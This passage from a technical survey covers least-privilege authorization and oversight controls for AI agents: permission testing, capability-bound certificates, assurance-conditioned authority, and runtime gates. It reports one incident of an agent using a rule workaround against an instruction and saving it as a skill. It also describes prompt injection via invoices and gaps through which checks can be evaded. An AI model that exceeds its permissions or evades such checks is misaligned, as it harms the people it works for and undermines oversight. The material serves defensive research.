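A successful rerun shows only that the agent can do the tested task without the removed permission. A test on a month of invoices with no duplicates would make the right to cancel duplicate payments look unnecessary. Two permissions may also be substitutes. If the agent can find a purchase order in either the accounting service or the mailbox, the task will succeed if either permission is removed but fail if both are. Evaluators who remove permissions one at a time should therefore rerun the whole job with the final, reduced set.

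### Whether models can write the policy

Asking a language model to list the needed permissions in advance would be much quicker. AuthBench, from *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, tests how well models do this on 120 command-line tasks. The model reads the task and the environment, then writes a policy for which files the agent may read, change or run. People reviewed the permissions that the benchmark counts as correct, and programs tested whether the task would succeed under each policy and whether a set of attacks would.

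Leading models often wrote policies that left out permissions the task required and granted others that were unused or sensitive. A developer therefore could not fix the policies just by telling the model to be more generous or stricter. More reasoning time did not help either. It made each model err more consistently in one direction, toward policies that were either too broad or too tight.

The paper proposes that the model first imagine carrying out the task and list everything it would use, then review the list and remove anything it cannot justify. This two-step method raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that tended to be too strict, and reduced successful attacks on every model tested.

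MiniScope's evaluation had similar results. Proprietary models chose the same scopes as its solver for 70% to 83% of requests, and open models for 20% to 34%. Models did worse when a service had many overlapping scopes. Progent's better results with model-written policies do not necessarily contradict these findings, because its task was probably easier. Its model chose among tools with names and descriptions and could revise the policy during the task, while an AuthBench model had to predict every file that a chain of programs would touch.

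### What permission settings leave open

Commercial agents let users choose how much the agent may do without asking, but the names of these settings can mislead. *AuthorityLens* (2026) found that the "ask" and "auto" modes of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, confine the agent to the same sandbox and differ in who reviews requests for more access. "Full access" changes the sandbox and affects whether any review takes place. Switching from "auto" to "ask" therefore changes the reviewer but does not reduce what the agent can do inside the sandbox without review.

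An automated reviewer can also miss things. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's own figures for a classifier that decides which of a coding agent's actions can run without asking the user. The classifier missed about nine of 52 actions (17%) that went beyond what the user had asked for. Anthropic had selected the 52 cases, so 17% is not the classifier's miss rate in ordinary use.

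A limit on an agent's access may work as intended and still allow more than a request requires. Ajar, a 2026 study cited by Parkinson and colleagues, concerns how to measure the privilege that agent defences leave open. In the invoice example, a gateway could allow only the 8 operations that the job needs. If a clerk then asks only to check one invoice, which takes 2 operations, the other 6 stay available throughout the task. The gateway would still pass any test of whether it blocks the 32 operations that the job does not need, so the excess access has to be measured separately.

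### When a limit blocks useful work

Tight limits can stop agents from doing their jobs. AgentDojo's tool filter uses a model to choose which tools a task needs and removes the rest before the agent starts. In Progent's evaluation, the filter reduced task success more than Progent did and also let more attacks through. It could only allow or block whole tools, so it removed some that tasks needed and kept some that attacks used. Progent's finer rules avoided much of this, so part of the lost task success comes from crude limits rather than from least privilege itself.

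Few studies report false denials, meaning legitimate actions that a limit refuses. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that false denials should be reported for every least-privilege system, along with delay and the burden on users, and notes that the field has no agreed criteria. AgentBound's figure is only indirect evidence of false denials. If developers had to correct 19.1% of the manifests, some of those servers would probably have failed in use, but a wrong manifest can also grant too much access. Every legitimate task still succeeded in SkillScope's test, but that result covers only the tasks tested.

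*Permission Denied* (2026), a paper on coding agents, offers a way to measure how restricting access affects an agent's success and expense. Its framework, Boundary-Bench, takes an existing set of coding tasks and adds restrictions on the network, the file system and administrator rights, each at one of three levels. Evaluators compare the results with an unrestricted run. The agent does not know about the restrictions in advance, so the test also shows how it responds when the system refuses a request.

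Asking the user avoids some false denials, but a person who approves nearly every request is unlikely to examine each one closely. Parkinson and colleagues, in their paper on elastic least privilege, cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, or users may have stopped reading them.

Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege, which would reduce the number of refusals and prompts. In most systems, the part of the agent that plans its actions gets no information about a limit until a call fails. Under elastic least privilege, the planner can weigh the privilege each option requires, as it would time or money. It would choose the plan that needs less access, request more when the task turns out to require it, and give up the extra access afterwards. The coding assistant that summarizes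 issues in one repository would start with two read-only tools and get the right to change code only when the user asked it to fix a failing build.

The idea has some experimental support. In the same team's rerun of ToolPrivBench, privilege labels reduced premature use of stronger tools by seven of the eight models. But the labels only inform the agent's choice. An agent that follows a hostile instruction may request more access for the attacker's purpose, and its request will look like any other.

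For the invoice agent, the company could set a fixed maximum on access and vary what the agent holds within it. The token would permit only the 8 needed operations, so no plan or email could lead the agent to delete a supplier. Within those 8, the agent would start each task with read access and would request payment access once it had matched an invoice to its purchase order. If the gateway refused a legitimate payment, a clerk could make it by hand and report the refusal, so that the company would have its own figure for false denials.

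## Tying access to the tested configuration

Suppose the company has cut the invoice agent's token to the 8 operations its job needs and has tested all of them. A month later, a developer adds a tool or the supplier updates the model. The token still works, so the accounting service accepts requests from the changed agent, which nobody has tested.

Several proposals would make an agent's access depend on what the company tested or approved, and some would withdraw it when the agent changes. The six discussed here are all preprints or self-published papers. Four have a single author, and teams drawn largely from industry wrote the other two. All the test results below come from the schemes' own designers.

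### Capability-bound certificates

Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, proposes giving each agent a certificate that works only while its tools stay the same. A certificate is a signed statement, and anyone with the signer's public key can check that nobody has altered it. The scheme also uses a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a piece of data. Changing one character of the data produces a different hash. The scheme works as follows:

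1. The issuer lists the agent's tools in a manifest. Each entry has the tool's name, version, permissions and a hash of its source code.
2. The issuer puts the manifest in a standard format and calculates one hash for the whole of it.
3. The issuer signs a certificate containing this hash, the model's provider, name and version, an expiry date, and limits such as how sensitive a credential the agent may use.
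4. When the agent asks to use a credential, a verifier checks the chain of signatures from the certificate back to an issuer it trusts.
5. The verifier recalculates the hash from the agent's current tools and refuses access if it differs from the one in the certificate.
6. The verifier also refuses if the credential is too sensitive for this agent or if the issuer has revoked the certificate.

In Zhou's main example, an issuer certifies a coding agent with two tools, a code generator and a unit test runner. The agent then gets a web browser from a plugin marketplace. An ordinary token would keep working, although the agent can now read hostile web pages and send code to outside sites. Under the scheme, the manifest now has three entries instead of two, so the hashes no longer match and the verifier refuses every request for a credential, including requests unrelated to the browser. The agent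 regains access only when a person or organization authorizes the new set of tools.

The same check detects when someone has changed a tool's code but kept its name and version, as long as the hash covers the code.

Basic verification took about 97 microseconds on a laptop-class processor, which corresponds to a chain of three signatures at about 33 microseconds each. With the other checks and a log entry, the scheme added about 0.62 milliseconds to a tool call, which typically takes 50 to 500 milliseconds. A more private version that lets an agent prove its certificate is valid without revealing all its tools took 13.8 milliseconds to verify.

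Zhou, who works at the company Genupixel, also ran seven attacks on a group of five agents that used real Claude models. The attacks included adding a tool, replacing a tool's code and switching to another model. The scheme detected all seven and raised no false alarms in 90 runs without an attack. OAuth and standard activity logs detected none of the attacks.

These results are weaker than they look, because the attacks are the kinds the checks were built to find. Adding a tool always changes the hash, so detecting the change confirms that the software works but is little evidence that it would stop a determined attacker. Zhou makes a similar point about a separate set of nine automated tests, which measure "algorithm correctness, not resistance to real-world attackers".

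### What a matching hash leaves open

A matching hash shows that the tools are the ones the issuer signed for, but not that anyone tested them. An issuer could sign a manifest of 12 tools without running a single test, and the certificate would pass every check. To connect the certificate to the evaluation, the invoice agent's evaluators could calculate the hash when they start testing and store it with their log of the operations they tested. The issuer would then sign only a manifest whose hash appears in that record. The record would also show which operations the tests missed.

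The certificate covers only part of the tested configuration. It lists the model and the tools but not the agent's standing instructions, and Zhou leaves out memories and user preferences because they change often. The manifest also lists each tool's declared permissions, which may differ from those the outside service enforces. If the accounting service added an operation to an existing scope, the invoice agent's token would permit more, but the hash would stay the same.

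Closed-source tools leave a larger gap. An issuer who cannot see a tool's code can hash only its public description, meaning its name, version and request format. The provider could then rewrite the tool without changing the hash. The manifest also does not distinguish between uses of a general-purpose tool. The entry for a shell is the same whether the agent uses it to list files or to delete them. Zhou acknowledges both limits.

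The verifier also needs an accurate list of the agent's current tools. In the more private version, the agent's own software recalculates the hash. An attacker who controlled that software could presumably submit the old list.

Naming a model in the certificate also doesn't prove which model produced an answer. Zhou suggests checking this by running the named model again on recorded inputs and comparing the two outputs character by character. If 50 outputs all match closely enough, the bound used earlier for clean test runs gives 99% confidence that at most about 9% of outputs would fail to match. But the method works only if a model gives nearly the same answer twice. In a test of nine models at their most predictable setting, the average match between two runs of the same model ranged from 98.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 16.9% for Kimi K2.5. The best threshold for telling models apart was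 a 14.6% match, so genuine runs of Kimi would often fall below it and look like a substitution.

### Behaviour certificates

*A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) proposes behaviour certificates as one of five controls for agents. A certificate lists the tools, files and commands an agent may use, and software around the agent enforces those limits. The agent's developer can supply the certificate, or a company can inspect the agent, approve it and sign its own certificate.

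Neelou and colleagues give the example of an assistant that reads invoices and schedules payments. An invoice contains a hidden instruction from an attacker to replace the supplier's bank account number with the attacker's. A certificate that makes the assistant read-only would prevent it from scheduling that payment, but also from scheduling legitimate ones. They also suggest a policy that a person must confirm bank account numbers. In their design, such policies are text in the model's prompt, so the model could fail to follow them.

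A behaviour certificate is a manifest that limits access, like AgentBound's, and is only loosely connected to testing. A company can use test results when deciding whether to approve an agent, but the design does not require this. The published description also has no rule that the certificate lapses when a tool's code changes, so an agent could keep its certificate after an update that made the original inspection irrelevant.

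Neelou and colleagues, a group of 18 that includes staff of AWS, Google, Meta and other large companies, warn that a badly configured certificate can create a false sense of security. Their paper reports no measurements of how well the certificates work or how much delay they add.

### Verification levels for skills

In *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, Metere (2026) uses a skill's level of verification to decide when a person must approve an agent's actions. A signature on a skill shows who endorsed it but not how it behaves. Without further evidence, a person would have to approve every irreversible call, and such frequent prompts can lead to careless approval.

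Each skill therefore carries a list of the actions it may take and one of four levels:

| Level | Basis | Irreversible calls that need separate approval |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Nobody has vouched for the skill's behaviour | All of them |
| Declared | A trusted signer has examined the skill and attests that it stays within its list | Those outside the list |
| Tested | The skill has also passed a test with agents prompted to be destructive | Those outside the list |
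| Formal | A machine-checked proof shows that the skill stays within its list | Those outside the list |

Irreversible calls include sending an email, making a payment and deleting a file on someone else's server. The software holds each change from a reversible call until it can commit or undo it. The formal level is still only a goal. The paper is inconsistent about calls outside the list. In one passage the software refuses them outright, but the rules for each level let a person approve them.

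The tested level ties access directly to a test. It applies only to the exact version of a skill that passed, identified by its hash, so any change to the skill invalidates the level. The agent cannot raise a skill's level during a session. It needs approval to edit a loaded skill, and someone must verify the edited version again before the next session.

But passing the test does not reduce the number of approvals, because a declared skill already has the same freedom once a signer vouches for it. For tested skills, the software adds a check that stops the session if its log of approved actions does not match what happened. A company that only wanted fewer interruptions would have little reason to go beyond "declared".

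The test is also narrower than its name suggests. Several agents instructed to delete or alter files take turns for a fixed number of rounds. Evaluators then compare the file changes with the log. Every change must match an approved action, and every approved action must match a change. A skill that passes has done nothing outside the log, but its actions may still have been wrong. If the invoice agent paid the right supplier £20,000 instead of £2,000, it would pass, because the comparison covers only the type of action and its target. In Metere's simulations, the software approved every irreversible request automatically.

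Across 27,000 simulated runs, the comparison raised no false alarms and found every fault that Metere had inserted. In another experiment, language models from ten families wrote attacks, and the software caught 76.3% of them. Metere says the misses were messages that contained no real fault. Metere works for Enclawed, which develops the software used in these tests.

### When test results stop applying

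A hash can detect changes only in the agent, but test results can also stop being relevant when the agent stays the same and its environment changes. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026), by an independent researcher, proposes reducing an agent's authority when this happens. The proposal, known as ACCA, requires evidence to be both valid and applicable. A genuine, up-to-date test report is valid, but it may not apply because current conditions differ from those of the test.

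The system works out what the agent may do in four steps:

1. It selects the evidence that is valid and applies to the present state of the agent and its surroundings.
2. It determines which claims about the agent that evidence supports.
3. It uses the company's policy to turn those claims into permissions, limits and approval requirements, which together form the agent's effective authority.
4. It keeps the effective authority within a ceiling that a person or organization has declared.

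Shajari writes this as:

effective authority = F(A, X, E*, C, P) ⪯ A

Here A is the ceiling on the agent's authority, X the present state, E* the evidence that is valid and applicable, C the claims that evidence supports, and P the policy. The symbol ⪯ means "no more permissive than". An agent can regain authority when new evidence arrives, but it cannot exceed the ceiling unless an authorized person raises it.

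#### A market shock

Shajari's main example is a trading agent that a firm has authorized to trade on its own. The firm tested it under assumptions about how much prices move, how easily the agent can find buyers and sellers, and how good its data is. A severe market disruption then breaks those assumptions, but the model, tools and credentials stay the same, so a capability-bound certificate would still match.

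The old test results are still a valid record of how the agent traded in normal markets, but they no longer apply, so they don't support the claim that it can trade safely on its own. Depending on the policy, the system might reduce the size of the agent's trades, require a person to approve each one, or let the agent only make recommendations. If new tests showed that the agent handled abnormal markets well, the system could restore the agent's authority.

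An order that the system approved just before the shock may still be waiting in a queue. ACCA gives each version of the agent's authority a number, called an epoch. Suppose the system approved the order under epoch 41, then responded to the shock by lowering the trading limit and starting epoch 42. When the order reaches the final check, the gateway rejects it because its epoch is out of date. The agent can submit it again under the new limit.

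Some changes do not affect authority. If the trading platform goes offline, the agent cannot trade, but the evidence about its trading is as good as before. ACCA therefore records which assumptions each piece of evidence depends on and reconsiders only the evidence that a change affects.

#### What the tests covered

Shajari tested ACCA on scripted trading scenarios with a simulated broker. The scenarios tested whether the system reduced and restored authority correctly, ignored irrelevant changes and rejected outdated orders. They did not cover other domains or show that ACCA prevents harmful behaviour. With a real broker, a change could arrive between the final check and the trade, and preventing that would require support from the service that carries out the trade.

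The design also relies on someone listing the right assumptions and on the system detecting when one fails. Suppose the company tested the invoice agent on 300 payments to long-standing suppliers, then bought a subsidiary with 500 suppliers the agent had never paid. If the evaluators had recorded "suppliers with at least a year of payments" as an assumption, the gateway could require a clerk's approval for payments to the new suppliers. Otherwise, the agent would pay all 500 with its full authority.

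### Runtime assurance contracts

*Trust Is Not a Score* proposes a runtime assurance contract, which sets conditions, called gates, that an agent must meet before each consequential action. While ACCA adjusts what an agent may do in general, the contract determines whether a particular action can go ahead. The gates include having fresh information, using a component eligible for the task, keeping complete records, and having a qualified reviewer available in time. If any gate fails or its result is unknown, the action cannot proceed, however well the agent scores on everything else.

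In the paper's medical example, an agent prepares a medication order from an out-of-date list of the patient's medicines. The contract makes the agent refresh the list and then send the order to a clinician. The clinician's approval applies only to the versions of the information, rules, component and order that the clinician reviewed, and it lapses if any of them changes before the agent places the order.

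The alternative is to add up several risks and block an action if the total is too high. The paper cites a vendor's example that multiplies three probabilities by weights and blocks a message if the sum reaches 0.6. A message that is 85% likely to be a request for someone's credentials, with no other sign of risk, would score:

0.45 × 0.85 ≈ 0.38

The system would let it through because the low scores for the other two risks offset the high one. A gate for credential requests could block it, but a score can work just as well if its threshold is low enough. The paper proves that when every warning is either on or off, the score and the gates make the same decisions if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight.

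The tests also show how much the contract depends on its detectors. The contract at first let through 7 of the author's 87 prepared faults, then none after the author improved the detectors on the same cases. A language model from a different company then wrote 79 new faults without seeing the detectors or the earlier cases, and the contract let 35 through. Some of these were flawed tests or faults that the detectors were not meant to find. Without them, the contract missed 16 of 62, about a quarter.

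In a separate test on 72 simulated requests to merge code, the contract made the right decision every time, but so did a conventional approval system that tracked the same versions and reviews. The study therefore gives no reason to prefer the contract to a conventional system with the same features. It does provide some evidence that tracking versions matters. On 18 sequences written to check the rules, the full contract made every decision correctly, while a variant that kept old approvals after a change got 13 right.

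### Resources and accounts acquired after release

An agent can gain access without any change to its tools, because a tool call can return something with its own permissions. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a tool that creates a cloud computer. The same call might return a machine that can only read the task's data or one with an administrator's account attached. The tool manifest is identical in both cases, so a capability-bound certificate would still match.

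Checking an agent's purchases does not limit the access it receives. An agent with permission to spend $20 on a read-only machine could stay within its budget, pay the right provider and still receive an administrator's credential. A spending limit would not catch an agent that opened four free accounts when its task allowed one. If the provider refunds a purchase but leaves the credential active, the agent keeps the access.

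Under the proposal, a program called a broker receives the new resource and quarantines it so the agent cannot use it. A second program queries the provider to find out what the resource actually permits. The broker activates the resource only if these permissions, combined with everything else the agent has acquired, stay within the limits for the task. The limits can cover combinations of permissions, so a task may allow an agent to read sensitive data or to publish material, but not both. After activation, the agent gets a reference to the resource and the broker keeps the real credential, so each later use goes through another check.

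If the invoice agent opened an account on a supplier's website to download a missing invoice, the broker would check whether the account could also place orders. The broker could then refuse to activate the account or block orders made through it. An evaluator should add the permissions of any activated account to the agent's granted permissions and count them as unexercised until someone tests them.

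Zhu and Wang, of the company Accentrust, tested the system on cases they had defined in advance. In simulated sequences for five types of resource, it accepted all 20 harmless ones and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In a test with real software for running isolated programs, both legitimate requests succeeded and none of the 16 unsafe ones started a program without authorization. The system's guarantees apply only if every new resource passes through the broker and the provider gives reliable information about what the resource permits. If that information is missing or ambiguous, the broker does not activate the resource.

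### When to repeat the evaluation

Issuing a new certificate takes much less computing time than repeating the tests. Zhou estimates that an agent with 10 tools and weekly updates would need about 520 certificate operations a year, at less than 100 microseconds each, or about a twentieth of a second in total. If each of those 520 updates led to 300 test runs, the company would need 156,000 runs a year.

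That burden gives companies a reason to sign new certificates without testing. Zhou suggests making signing less work by renewing certificates automatically and by letting a manifest accept any minor version of a tool instead of one exact version. Both would keep the agent running but could let untested changes through. Automatic renewal would be safer if it required a passed test for the current version.

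A company can save more by matching the tests to the change. Testing the invoice agent's 8 operations and their 28 pairs 300 times each takes 10,800 runs. If only the tool for making payments changes, the evaluators could test payments and the 7 pairs that include them, which takes 2,400. A hash can't guide this choice, because correcting a typing error in a tool's description and adding a new payment tool both simply produce a mismatch. Someone has to judge what the change could affect:

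| Change to the invoice agent | Does a capability-bound certificate stop matching? | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Yes, if the provider reports it | Repeat the full evaluation |
| New or altered tool | Yes, unless a closed-source tool keeps the same description | Test its operations and the pairs that include them |
| Tool removed | Yes | Repeat a sample of tests, since the agent may turn to another tool |
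| New standing instructions | No | Repeat a sample, and the full evaluation if the results differ |
| Token permits more operations | Only if someone updates the manifest | Remove the new operations or test them |
| Accounting service changes what an operation does | No | Test that operation |
| New types of supplier or payment | No | Require approval until tests cover them |

Three of the seven changes would always leave the certificate valid, so a company that relied on the hash alone would not know that it needed to test after them. The company also needs to monitor the token's scopes, the agent's instructions and the conditions in which the agent works. The legal rules discussed earlier on changes to an approved system may require a new assessment in some of these cases.

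The proposals disagree about an agent's memory. Zhou treats stored memories as part of ordinary use, while Shajari counts lasting memory and learned skills among the changes that may call for less authority. An incident described in *Trust Is Not a Score* supports Shajari. An agent found a way around the rules of its task environment, used it despite an instruction not to, and saved it as a reusable skill. Its developers had not added a tool or replaced the model.

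Testing the invoice agent after every new memory would be impractical if the agent stored one for each invoice. The company could separate memories that record facts, such as a supplier's telephone number, from those that change how the agent works, such as a rule to skip the purchase order for small amounts. The agent could save facts freely, but a new procedure would need approval and a test before use. The distinction will sometimes be unclear, since a bank account number is a fact, but a wrong one could send a payment to a thief.

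The company also has to decide what the agent may do while the tests run. A capability-bound certificate blocks everything until someone issues a new one, so a change to the payment tool would stop the invoice agent even from reading invoices. Temporarily reducing the agent's authority, as ACCA does, would cause less disruption. After a change to the payment tool, the agent could still read invoices and match them to purchase orders while a clerk approved each payment. A change of model could affect everything the agent does, so the company would have a stronger reason to keep the old version in service until the new one passed.
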